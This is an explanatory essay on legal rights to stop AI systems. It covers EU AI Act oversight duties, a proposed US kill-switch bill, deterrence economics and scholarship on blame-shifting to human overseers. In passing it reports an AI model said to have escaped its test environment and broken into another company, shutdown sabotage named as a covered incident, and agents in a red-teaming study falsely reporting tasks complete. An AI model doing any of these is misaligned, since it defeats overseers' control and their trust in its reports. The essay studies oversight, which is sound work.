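# Human oversight rights over AI as a means of deterrence and accountability

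## Stop rights over AI and the duties that come with them

An intervention right, or stop right, is a person's legal power to override, interrupt or shut down an AI system in use. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), which entered into force in August 2024, includes such a right. Two members of the US Congress proposed a different kind of stop rule in July 2026. The AI Act also sets duties to keep records, assign people to watch the system, report accidents and pay fines for breaches.

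Many AI systems act so fast that a person with the right to stop them may often do so only after much of the harm is done. An AI agent is a system that plans a task and carries out the steps itself, using outside tools such as email and databases. Suppose a large employer uses one to screen job applications, rank the candidates and send the rejections. The agent starts to misread a date field and turns down everyone who has changed jobs since spring. Monitoring software raises an alert within a second. The overseer, the person the employer assigned to watch the system, with the right to intervene, opens the alert five minutes later. At ten applications a second, the agent has rejected 3,000 people by then.

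When the overseer presses stop, the agent halts. This spares everyone still in the queue but comes too late for the 3,000. If the queue had been shorter or the agent faster, the stop would have spared nobody. The right to stop the agent would then have been only nominal control, meaning a right to intervene that exists on paper but that no one can use in time to prevent harm.

Even then, one defence of the right to stop is that its value lies in what comes with it. Four elements matter most: a named person who must answer for the system; automatic, time-stamped logs of what the system did and under whose authority; written authority that sets out who may stop the system and when; and liability, the legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty for harm or breach. The argument is that a company that expects to explain those 3,000 letters afterwards will test the date field beforehand. Whether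 companies do behave this way is an empirical question. On the four elements, the legal texts require less than the defence needs.

### Control, oversight and accountability

The AI Act's term "human oversight" covers several different activities. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control from oversight. *Control* means operational and technical measures that people take before or during a system's use to prevent failure. *Oversight* either comes afterwards or belongs to policy and governance. It detects failures, repairs them, or gives someone a reason to prevent the next one. A stop button is a form of control, and so is a fixed cap on rejections per minute, which needs no human. Manheim and Homewood give the example of fuel injector pumps, which run too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers set limits in advance. Liability, appeals to a human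 reviewer and accident reports are forms of oversight.

The alert in the recruitment case is near the line between control and oversight. Manheim and Homewood class anomaly detection as oversight, but say it prevents harm only if the person who receives the alert has a working control to use. They also allow that the line depends on where managers set the boundary of the system. A factory's quality inspectors can be classed as part of a controlled process or as overseers of it. Still, the distinction clarifies the argument about stop rights, because anyone who defends these rights for their side effects is conceding that control may fail and relying on oversight instead.

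*Accountability* has a narrower meaning than either word. In a widely used 2007 definition, Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, described it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. By this definition, even a complete log produces no accountability if no outside body reads it. Liability is one such consequence, though a court can order a firm to pay without hearing much explanation.

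### The AI Act as a chain of duties

Most of the Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These are AI systems for sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring (Annex III), and AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices (Annex I). *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) notes that recruitment agents fall under Annex III. The Act doesn't define agents, but the paper finds that they meet every element of the Act's definition of an AI system.

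The duties fall on the provider and the deployer. The *Article 14* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines the provider as the party that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. It defines the deployer as the party that uses the system under its own authority. In the recruitment case, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

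| Article | Who owes it | Duty | Must anyone react in real time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(d)–(e) | Provider | Build the system so that overseers can override, reverse or stop it | Not to comply; yes for a stop to avert harm |
| 13(3)(d) | Provider | Describe the oversight measures in the instructions for use | No |
| 12 | Provider | Build in automatic logging | No |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | No |
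| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | No |
| 17(1)(m) | Provider | Set out the responsibilities of management and staff | No |
| 26(2) | Deployer | Assign competent overseers with authority | Not to assign them; yes for them to step in |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days | No |
| 99 | Provider or deployer in breach | Pay fines | No |

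Most of the chain would therefore work just as well for a system that finishes its job in a millisecond. The exception is the power to stop the system, which is worded less strongly than "stop button" suggests. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14* requires a provider to supply the system so that overseers can, "as appropriate and proportionate", decide not to use it, override or reverse its output, or stop it in a safe state. The article doesn't require anyone to stop the system, and it sets no reaction time.

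The Act does require measures that match the system's risks, its autonomy and its context of use. A regulator could therefore argue that a provider whose agent rejects ten people a second must supply a stop that works at that speed, which in practice would have to be automatic. The provider could reply that the Act requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate" and, for measures built into the system, only "when technically feasible". Official guidance might settle the point, but Nannini and colleagues report that, as of early 2026, the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, had published none specifically on agents. In their view, a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace cannot at present meet the Act's requirements.

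The power to reverse an output depends less on speed. The employer can reopen the 3,000 applications the next morning, with some embarrassment, but nobody can reverse a collision.

According to the European Commission's text of *Article 13*, the provider's instructions for use must describe the oversight measures and, where relevant, how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs. If the instructions told an employer to set up the alert and it never did, it could hardly plead ignorance. The provider could itself be at fault if it left the alert out of the instructions.

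The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires that high-risk systems can record events automatically over their lifetime, but it is vaguer about what the logs must contain. The recorded events must help people to spot risks and monitor the system. Only logs for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, must also identify the people who verified a result. The recruitment agent's log should therefore let an investigator trace the faulty filter. It need not show who was on watch that night or on whose authority the agent was running, which the investigator would need to know to attribute the failure to a person.

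Record retention is the other weak point. In Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, Article 18 requires the provider to keep technical documentation and the papers of its quality management system for ten years after the system goes on the market. Article 19 requires the provider to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months, and only to the extent that it controls them. A provider can therefore delete the record of what its system did more than nine years before it may discard the description of how the company meant to behave. While the logs exist, Article 21 lets a competent authority demand access to them. Even then, as Manheim and Homewood stress, an audit helps only if the auditors can work out from the logs what went wrong.

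The European Commission's text of *Article 26* comes closest to requiring a named person. The deployer must assign oversight to natural persons with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, so someone at the employer must have the power to halt the recruitment agent without asking permission first. But the article does not require the deployer to publish or even record that person's name, and it leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources.

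The European Commission's text of *Article 17* requires providers to have a written quality management system that includes "an accountability framework setting out the responsibilities of the management and other staff". The framework puts authority in writing to some extent, though it can apparently consist of job titles. It has to cover record-keeping and incident reporting, among other things, and may be simpler in a small firm. A draft European standard for this article, prEN 18286, would go a little further by assigning responsibility to top management, according to the German technical association VDE.

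Practitioners who advise deployers tend to read more into these articles than the text contains. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns companies that "an organizational chart is not an oversight control". It says proper evidence consists of a named reviewer, that person's decision authority, the trigger for intervening, the escalation route and a record of what happens when the system misbehaves. This is close to the arrangement that defenders of stop rights have in mind, but it is advice on proving compliance, and an employer could dispute it.

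The right to stop an AI system becomes a duty once the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions. Article 26 then obliges the deployer to inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and to suspend use. This duty falls on the organisation, not the overseer, and a suspension the following morning might well satisfy it.

The provider must then report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products. The European Commission's text of *Article 73* allows at most 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for widespread infringements and for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. After reporting, the provider must investigate. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way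 that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. *AI Act* (2025), the European Commission's notice opening a consultation on these reports, lists accountability and early detection of risks among their aims. In Bovens's terms, Article 73 brings the provider, as the actor, before the authority, as the forum.

These duties are enforced with fines. Under Article 99 as amended, shown on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* page, the maximum fine for breaching the main provider and deployer duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. For larger companies, the percentage sets the maximum once turnover exceeds €500 million. Authorities setting a fine must consider, among other factors, the technical and organisational measures the company had taken, whether it reported the breach itself, and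 whether it acted negligently. Paperwork can therefore lower a fine, which gives firms a reason to prepare it, but also a reason to prepare it just for show.

Article 99's list of offences with a €15 million ceiling does not include failure to report an incident. Member states must still set penalties for any infringement, and for companies that the AI Office supervises directly, a 2026 amendment extends the same ceiling to breaches outside the list. All these fines apply to "operators", which include providers, deployers, importers and distributors. The employee who opened the alert five minutes late is not an operator, so Article 99 does not apply to that person. The rejected applicants receive none of the money from fines. Other law, such as the revised Product Liability Directive, governs compensation.

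### When the duties start to apply

As of December 2026, few of these provisions bind anyone. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain every article in the table except 73 and 99. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Lawmakers postponed the sections because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the competent authorities.

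Articles 73 and 99 kept their earlier dates, but the Omnibus also postponed the rules in Section 1 on which systems count as high-risk. Until those rules apply, it is hard to see what the reporting duty can cover.

A further provision affects deterrence, meaning a change in conduct beforehand because a sanction may follow. Systems already on the market when Chapter III starts to apply stay outside the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly. A provider that lawfully sells even one copy of a model before the deadline may keep selling identical copies afterwards without meeting those duties. A recruitment agent that reaches the market in November 2027 and never changes would need no stop button and no logs under the Act. That gives providers some reason to launch early, although few AI products stay the same for long. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public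 authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

The European Union took AI in machinery, such as factory robots, out of the ordinary high-risk regime and told the Commission to carry the relevant requirements over into the Machinery Regulation, with effect by August 2028. The articles to be carried over include those on the stop, logs, the accountability framework and incident reports. They do not include Article 26, so deployers of these machines will have no duty to assign a competent overseer with authority unless another law imposes one.

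### The American bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require a kill switch for AI. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. It is not law, and it lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. The announcement from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), cites an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face. It also states that developers of powerful models currently have no duty to maintain a working ability to intervene.

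The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power. The imaginary recruitment company would probably not be covered, but the developer of the model inside its agent might be. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to require each covered company to maintain the technical means to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The duty is to have these controls, so compliance doesn't depend on how quickly anyone uses them.

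The Secretary could also order a firm to use it, but only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage qualifies. Some events that may come before any damage also qualify, such as a system sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. A firm has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the order remains in effect in the meantime.

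Of the four elements, the bill covers only one form of liability and a small part of logging. Civil penalties run up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. The company pays these penalties, and the bill makes no provision for victims. Minor violations and technical defects that the company corrects within 30 days of discovery are exempt.

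The bill would require a firm to preserve its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and telemetry (operating data) once it receives an order, but would not require it to keep logs before then. Lieu's office says the bill would preserve forensic records "so we actually learn from failures", but a company that had recorded little before the order would have little to preserve. Firms would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it, the same outer limit as in Europe.

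The bill does not name a responsible person within the company. It specifies who in government may issue an order and how a firm can appeal, but it leaves the company to decide which employee may shut the system down and whether that employee needs a superior's consent outside working hours. Nonpublic information that a firm submits would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so apart from the courts, only the Department of Homeland Security can question the company. The department must report to Congress after an order but does not have to give an explanation to the people the system harmed.

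## The case that oversight duties deter even when nobody can react

Defenders of stop rights can grant that the overseer in the recruitment case came too late for the 3,000. They argue that the duties attached to a stop right improve decisions made months earlier, when the provider chooses how much to test and the employer chooses where to send the alerts. The argument has the following steps.

### From a stop right to a tested date field

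If the right to stop an AI system belongs to "the company" in general, nobody knows whose job it is to press stop at two in the morning, so the employer has to give that right to a specific person.

The overseer needs authority and information. Someone has to put in writing that the overseer may halt the agent without asking a superior, and someone has to decide what the overseer sees and what triggers an alert. Deciding on alerts is also useful in itself. To set an alert for too many rejections, staff must first work out how many are normal and what might raise the number, which gives them a fair chance of thinking of the date field. Some of the benefit may therefore come before anyone has thought about sanctions.

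Carrying out oversight duties leaves records: the letter of appointment, the training register, the alert settings with the date of each change, and the times of the alert and the stop. Even when the stop comes too late, an investigator can see the five-minute gap between the alert and the stop and, if the company kept its record of the settings, who routed the alert to an inbox that nobody watched at night.

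The records make it possible to establish who was responsible. The provider may have shipped a faulty date reader, or the employer's staff may have changed the date format in their own database. The overseer may have ignored a clear warning, or may have asked in March for a cap on rejections that a manager refused because it would slow hiring. Each of these causes would implicate a different party, but they all look the same to a rejected applicant.

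Attribution makes a sanction more likely, sometimes abruptly. Shavell's (2005) survey of the economics of accident law, *Liability for Accidents*, describes the traditional rule that a defendant is liable only if the probability that it caused the harm exceeds 50%. Suppose that without records a judge would put the probability at 45% for the provider, 45% for the employer and 10% for something else. Neither company exceeds the threshold, so neither is liable. Shavell points out that a firm that can count on staying below the threshold has no motive to reduce the risk. One line in a log could raise the provider's probability from 45% to 90%, which would make it liable.

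The last step is the one that matters for safety, because when a sanction is more likely, the firm has more reason to take precautions that prevent the harm, and the time to take them is before deployment.

A law could require logs and impose liability without giving anyone a right to stop the system. Adding that right forces the company to decide who is in charge. The company could then hardly argue that the system was beyond anyone's control, because one of its employees had written authority to halt it.

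### What a precaution is worth to a firm

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, set out economists' standard model of such choices. He assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources, so they commit fewer offences when conviction becomes more likely or the punishment grows. He meant the model to cover white-collar crime and traffic violations as well as robbery, so it extends fairly naturally to a company that skips a test it ought to run.

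Shavell gives the corresponding model for accidents. Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h the harm. A firm that must pay for all the harm it causes will choose x to minimise x + p(x)h. That sum is also the total cost to society, so the firm takes the right amount of care without an official telling it how much to take.

Neither model is about AI or oversight. For a single precaution, though, the two together suggest a short test. A firm that looks only at expected costs buys the precaution if

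**c < d × a × S**

Here c is the yearly cost of the precaution and d is how much it lowers the yearly probability of harm. The chance of attribution, a, is the chance that someone traces the harm to the firm and a sanction follows. S is the sanction the firm itself bears.

In an invented example, better testing of the recruitment agent costs €0.6 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a serious failure by three percentage points, so d is 0.03. The sanction is €100 million.

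| Situation | a | S borne by the firm | Expected gain per year | Does the firm buy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor records | 0.1 | €100m | €0.3m | No |
| Threshold | 0.2 | €100m | €0.6m | Indifferent |
| Good records | 0.5 | €100m | €1.5m | Yes |
| Good records, but others bear four-fifths of the sanction | 0.5 | €20m | €0.3m | No |

Moving from poor to good records changes the decision, even though the agent, the test and the fine stay the same. The calculation does not include reaction time. The last row weakens the defence, because good records lose their effect if the firm can pass most of the sanction to someone else.

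Reaction time enters the formula through r, the share of cases in which a human stop would prevent the harm. The precaution then matters only in the remaining cases, so its value to the firm falls to (1 − r) × d × a × S. With good records, a stop that works seven times out of ten cuts that value from €1.5 million to €0.45 million, and the firm skips the testing. A purely nominal control, for which r is zero, leaves the firm with the strongest reason to take precautions. But this holds only if the managers know that the control is nominal. If they wrongly believe the stop button works, they will cut back on testing.

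American courts often judge negligence by a similar comparison, the Learned Hand formula. A party is negligent if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, times the size of the loss, L. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies this formula to human oversight. If P is the risk that the precaution removes, the court's test is the same as the firm's would be if the harm were certain to be attributed to the firm and the sanction equaled the whole loss. With a loss of €100 million, the court would expect the firm to spend up to €3 million on the precaution. The firm with poor records would spend no more than €0.3 million. Defenders of oversight duties want to narrow that gap.

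### Why not simply raise the fine?

In the formula, doubling S has the same effect as doubling a. If records are expensive and overseers unreliable, legislators could leave attribution at 10% and raise the penalty instead.

Becker's analysis gives this idea some support. In his model, certainty of punishment deters more than severity only when offenders like risk, although people with experience of the courts tend to believe this is true generally. Offenders who are neutral towards risk respond equally to the same percentage increase in either, and those who dislike risk respond more to severity. Because catching offenders costs money, the cheapest policy against these last two groups is to catch very few and punish them very hard. Shavell reaches a related result for damages. If injurers who ought to pay for harm h are found liable only with probability q, the court should award h/q. If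 that probability were 10%, a firm found liable for €100 million of harm would owe €1 billion.

The AI Act does not allow fines to grow like that. Even if attribution were certain, testing would pay for itself only if the firm in the example faced a sanction of more than €20 million. The Act's ceiling of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover reaches €20 million only for companies with a turnover of about €670 million or more. At a = 0.5, the required turnover is about €1.3 billion. For smaller companies, compensation claims or lost customers would have to make up the difference, and some firms could not pay a very large award. When the law limits S, the main way left to strengthen deterrence is to raise a.

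Better records also make it cheaper to catch offenders. Becker lists fingerprinting and wiretapping among the technologies that lower the cost of obtaining convictions, and automatic logs seem to belong on the same list. Because the firm pays for the log, the state gets a higher chance of attribution without hiring many more investigators.

### What has to be true for the defence to work

Under the formula, a precaution that does not work has no value. With good records, the testing must lower the yearly risk by at least 1.2 percentage points to be worth €0.6 million. If nobody could have foreseen the failure, d is close to zero, and no amount of logging will have made the firm more careful beforehand.

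The chance of attribution, a, is the product of four chances. The relevant record has to exist, it has to point to a party, someone has to bring a case or open an investigation, and the court or authority has to impose the sanction. If each step succeeds two times out of three once the previous one has succeeded, a is 16/81, just under 0.2, and the firm in the example does not buy even though each step usually succeeds. If a firm keeps logs only for the AI Act's minimum period of six months, an applicant who first complains in month seven may find that the log no longer exists.

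Deterrence also requires that failures be traced to the firm. Suppose investigators attribute half of all failures to somebody, but blame the overseer in 70% of those cases. Only 15% of failures are then traced to the firm (a = 0.15), and the testing no longer pays. This is the danger behind the term "moral crumple zone", which describes an operator who takes the blame for a system he or she barely controlled.

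The firm must also bear enough of the sanction, at least 40% when a = 0.5. Contracts between provider and deployer can push its share below that, as can the common practice of dividing damages among several defendants. Shavell shows that the effect of dividing damages depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, where fault is irrelevant, firms that act independently and split the damages each take too little care, because none of them bears the whole harm. Under a negligence rule, a firm that skimps on care while the others are careful pays all the damages, which restores the incentive.

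Insurance can weaken deterrence by making the insurer pay the sanction instead of the firm. But Htin argues that premiums can also deter, because a firm will adopt a safety measure if it costs less than the extra premium for going without it. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the measure is in place.

A harder problem is that the firm usually decides how much to record. Suppose the yearly risk of failure in the example is 5% before testing and 2% after it. With good records and no testing, the firm faces an expected sanction of €2.5 million a year. Testing cuts this to €1 million, a net gain of €0.9 million after the firm pays for the tests. Thinning out the logs instead, until a falls from 0.5 to 0.1, cuts it to €0.5 million, a gain of €2 million at no cost. The firm therefore gains more from keeping poor records than from testing, so the defence needs rules on what a log must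 contain and a penalty for not having one. Htin reads the EU's revised Product Liability Directive as a step in that direction. If an AI system's complexity makes it excessively difficult for a victim to explain how the harm came about, the court must presume the causal link, and a developer without evidence such as logs would struggle to rebut it.

Records of care matter separately from records of harm. Under strict liability a court needs to know what harm the defendant caused, but under negligence it must also compare the defendant's care with a standard. Shavell notes that courts leave out of that standard any kind of care they can't observe, so firms have no legal reason to choose the right amount of it. Written test results let courts include testing in the standard. Weak evidence can also lead to too much care. Shavell finds that when courts make moderate errors in judging how careful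 a firm was, firms tend to overspend on care to leave themselves a margin. Better records would then save a careful firm money and might reduce its precautions without making anyone worse off.

Whether oversight duties deter depends on what managers believe when they set the testing budget. If managers first learn of a log in court, it may help the victims, but it deterred nobody. Becker's approach requires the people who decide on precautions to have some idea of the odds and respond to them, but they don't need to know the odds perfectly or calculate them instantly.

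### How far legal scholars take the argument

*Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022) comes closest to making this case. It starts from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, with exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a statute authorises. Under the first two exceptions, the person can at least demand that a human intervene.

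The usual explanation for this rule is that people should be able to contest what a machine decides about them. Lazcoz and de Hert think a second reason gets too little attention, which is that human intervention keeps organisations from abdicating responsibility for their own decisions. The GDPR's accountability principle obliges an organisation to comply and to be able to prove it. They take this to mean that somebody must control the processing and be able to demonstrate that control with documents. Before using an automated system to make significant decisions about people, the organisation has to carry out a data protection impact assessment, which they think should record how far humans are involved and at what stage. An employer that had to record that its system made ten decisions per second, and that its one overseer was alerted by email and typically took five minutes to respond,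 would at least have noticed that the overseer could not keep up.

Authorities do impose sanctions under this rule. Lazcoz and de Hert report that in June 2021 the Italian data protection authority fined the delivery platform Foodinho €2.6 million over the algorithms that managed its riders, partly for not taking the safeguards that Article 22 requires. But they also describe Article 22 as an unenforceable, second-class right, and say that authorities rarely enforced its 1995 predecessor. In the formula's terms, *a* has been low. Lazcoz and de Hert also insist that human intervention will not work without wider governance. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, a later article that draws on their work, calls for continuous assessment of whether human control is effective, and warns that without such assessment, oversight could leave the affected people worse off.

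*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025), an article on oversight and fairness in the AI Act, links human oversight to deterrence through liability. An AI system has no legal personality, so no court can hold it liable. Human oversight makes it easier to allocate liability to someone, and liability both compensates victims and discourages people from breaking the rules. The article draws this account of oversight's purpose from the literature and offers no evidence that companies respond this way.

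They also doubt that the Act delivers it. The provider chooses the technical oversight measures, although the deployer knows where and on whom the system will be used, and the Act doesn't require the two to cooperate on the design. It also contains little on oversight by the organisation as a whole. Accountability may therefore fall on people who lack the capacity to exercise it, above all the appointed overseer, whom Corrêa and colleagues call the last and weakest link in the chain. They argue that the deployer should define and test the overseer's tasks before assigning them, and should answer for them. This would shift responsibility back to the deployer, which has the budget.

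Laws may require human involvement for very different purposes. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine roles for a "human in the loop", which they define as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision. The last column of the table applies their list to the late overseer.

| Role | What the human is there for | Does arriving five minutes late defeat it? |
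|---|---|---|
| Corrective | To catch errors, adjust for individual circumstances or counter bias | Yes, unless someone can reverse the decision |
| Resilience | To act as a backstop when the system breaks down | Yes, for harm already done |
| Justificatory | To give reasons for a decision | No |
| Dignitary | To show respect for the person whom the decision affects | Not if a human still hears that person |
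| Accountability | To ensure that someone is liable or responsible | Not for the firm; for the overseer, see below |
| Stand-in | To show that someone has done something about the worry | No |
| Friction | To slow the system or its adoption | No, because the system has to wait |
| "Warm body" | To preserve a human job | No |
| Interface | To help people deal with the system | No |

A person can fill most of these roles even if they react slowly, which gives some support to the case for oversight duties. But several of the roles do nothing for safety. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are there as stand-ins, whether or not they do any useful work. They argue neither for nor against having a human in the loop, but they object that lawmakers add one without working out what the person should do.

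On accountability, they say that a human may legitimately bear responsibility provided he or she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Our overseer had the power and perhaps the judgement, but got the information late and had no time. By this standard it would be wrong to hold the overseer responsible for the 3,000. Someone else would have to answer for them, such as the manager who approved the testing budget and had months to think about it. A fair version of the defence therefore needs a responsible person further up, or the firm itself, as well as a named overseer.

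The friction role deals with speed more directly. If the agent had been required to wait for human approval after every 500 rejections, it would have stopped after 50 seconds and harmed at most 500 people before anyone looked. This is prevention and doesn't depend on deterrence. But the waiting removes much of the speed that the employer was paying for, and the overseer may start approving batches without reading them.

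Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state which role they intend a human overseer to play, because each role needs different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who explains decisions needs insight into them, but not the power to change them. If the human is there only to absorb liability, being present may be enough. Lawmakers who are reluctant to choose could require companies to state their overseers' role. They could then apply lighter scrutiny to well-argued answers and punish evasion with fines or a presumption of bad faith. That would fit the causal chain well, because if an employer declared its overseer an error-corrector and then sent the alerts to an unwatched inbox, its own declaration would be evidence against it.

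Htin shifts attention even further from the moment of the alert. If a hospital uses AI to find tumours from patterns that no doctor can see, the doctor's burden of verifying the result approaches infinity, and a court may conclude that nobody was negligent. Htin would measure care by what companies can do in advance or afterwards, when no quick reaction is needed. Deployers would design the work around human abilities and train operators for failures. Developers would have to show that the system is robust, and both would monitor it and report what goes wrong.

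### Answering for harm that nobody could have stopped

A company might accept this argument about incentives and still object that it is unfair to make anyone answer for an event that no one could have stopped at the time. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) give a moral reply to this objection in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*.

Their example is a secretary agent, an AI that handles professional correspondence for the head of a research group. It processes dozens of items an hour, sorting messages, drafting routine replies, arranging meetings, turning down unimportant requests and passing the rest to her. She might as well not have the agent if she approved each action, but she would miss much of what she cares about if she only looked at overall patterns now and then.

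Baum and colleagues propose that she exercise oversight mainly before the agent acts. She writes what they call a normative agenda, which sets out what the agent should pursue, what it may not do, which considerations it should weigh, and when it must hand a case back to her. Afterwards she reads the logs, compares what happened with what she wanted, and revises the agenda. She still intervenes in the ordinary way in the cases she has told the agent to escalate.

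In the example, the agent declines a series of meetings over a week, each for a sensible reason, but most of the people it turns away are students seeking supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. It also forwards an unpublished manuscript to the wrong correspondent. The agent's user foresaw neither problem and had no real chance to catch either as it happened.

They hold that she must answer for both. As a supervisor and a colleague, she already had a duty to guard against neglecting students and leaking confidential work, and when an agent does the work, she does this by writing and revising the agenda. They borrow a principle from the legal philosopher R. A. Duff that what people must answer for afterwards depends on what they had a duty to guard against beforehand. On this principle, the issue is whether her agenda and checks were adequate to her role, and whether she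 could have intercepted a particular message doesn't settle that.

Being answerable, in this sense, means owing an explanation to those with standing to demand one, such as the student or the manuscript's author. She deserves blame only if she can neither justify what happened nor excuse it. She may justify it by showing that the agenda was sound and the agent ranked the requests correctly. Or she may concede a fault and offer an excuse, for instance that she could not reasonably have known about the gap. The duty to answer is *strict*, as some legal offences are, in that it holds even if she did nothing wrong.

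The philosopher David Shoemaker's account of answerability is an obstacle to this. On his view, people are answerable for a harm only if it reflects their judgement, so that it would make sense for them to look back and adjust how they decide. They must also have had access to the reasons against what they did, including an opportunity to respond to those reasons at the time. If the harm was unforeseeable, they had no such opportunity. On Shoemaker's account, a group leader whose agenda was flawless is therefore not answerable for the harm, because the leader has nothing to revise.

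Baum and colleagues adopt a reply by their co-author Maximilian Kiener. Kiener accepts that answerability requires an opportunity to respond to reasons, but he distinguishes two kinds of opportunity. One is the chance to notice a reason at the moment of action and act on it. The other is an earlier chance to take meaningful precautions against a *type* of harm. Someone who takes precautions against leaks is already responding to the reasons against them. The group leader had this earlier chance every time she wrote or revised the agenda, even though the particular leak surprised her.

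This is the right kind of argument for stop rights because it makes a person's responsibility independent of reaction time. Its strength depends on how broadly the type of harm is described. She could certainly take precautions against "a leak of confidential work", but perhaps not against "a leak through a kind of exchange that nobody had ever seen". The paper resolves this by holding her responsible for whatever her role required her to protect. That works well for confidentiality, which every researcher knows about, but less well for a new use of AI in which nobody has yet agreed what each role includes.

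The account also does not go as far as the economic argument. Having to explain oneself is a light sanction compared with €100 million, and Baum and colleagues leave open who must compensate whom. Their analysis covers only a single human principal, and they say that extending it to an institution would need further work. Most deployers the AI Act is aimed at are institutions, including the employer in the recruitment case.

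The moral account handles shared responsibility better, though. If the group leader's agenda was reasonable and the software failed to follow it, the provider must answer. Sometimes both must answer, and each is then fully answerable, because responsibility, unlike a damages award, is not divided among the people who share it. The employer in the last row of the deterrence table could shed four-fifths of the bill and still owe a full explanation.

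Baum and colleagues' proposal relies heavily on logs, and they acknowledge that agents' reports are not always reliable. They cite a red-teaming study by Shapira and colleagues, in which researchers deliberately tried to make live agents fail. Some agents reported a task as complete when the state of the underlying system showed that it was not. An investigator would therefore need logs from the system itself and could not rely on the agent's own account. Baum and colleagues conclude that if no one can make a high-risk agent properly overseeable, the right course is to postpone deployment.

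They also warn that their approach could produce an illusion of control. Agendas, inspection reports and revision histories look like control whether or not anyone exercises it, and a company can turn the procedure into "oversight theatre" that satisfies a regulator without changing how the system behaves. They believe that their requirements make such theatre easier to recognise, but not that they prevent it. An agenda that gives reasons is harder to fake than a checklist, and an inspection that covers weeks of the agent's conduct is harder to fake than a signature. In the secretary's case, an outsider could tell that nobody was inspecting the system if the logs showed students turned away week after week and the agenda had not changed since the first day.

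## The case that oversight duties shift blame and replace safety with paperwork

Critics of this defence make two separate objections. First, the overseer takes the blame despite often having had the least control, so the firm has little reason to change anything. Second, firms meet the duties with job titles and documents while the system stays as dangerous as it was. A firm can be open to one objection and not the other. For example, it might test its stop button every month but still let a night-shift employee take the blame for a failure. Another firm might pay every fine itself but never have tested its stop button.

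### The overseer as crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, took the term "moral crumple zone" from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator instead protects the technical system's reputation by absorbing the blame. Elish attributes this to more than managers looking for a scapegoat. Complex systems spread control over designers, managers and software, but regulations and news reports still treat the person at the controls as the one in charge.

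At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators switched off emergency cooling pumps because they thought the system held too much water. The control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water, so the operators had to infer its level from a tank that stayed full throughout the accident. Newspapers blamed human error. The presidential commission described systemic problems, but it also wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

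Elish's aviation example is closer to stop rights. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot handed control to a crew whose two younger pilots had mostly flown highly automated aircraft, and the plane crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. Under American certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot counts as having failed. A law that required only that an AI system have a stop function could treat overseers the same way.

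Elish's evidence concerns public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and she does not address legal liability. Melanie Fink, a professor of European law at Leiden, finds a similar danger in the law. According to Nannini and colleagues, Fink warns in her analysis of Article 14 that a human overseer may become a "liability sponge", held responsible for failures that the overseer could not realistically prevent. Nannini and colleagues add that this can create a trade-off between oversight and other safeguards.

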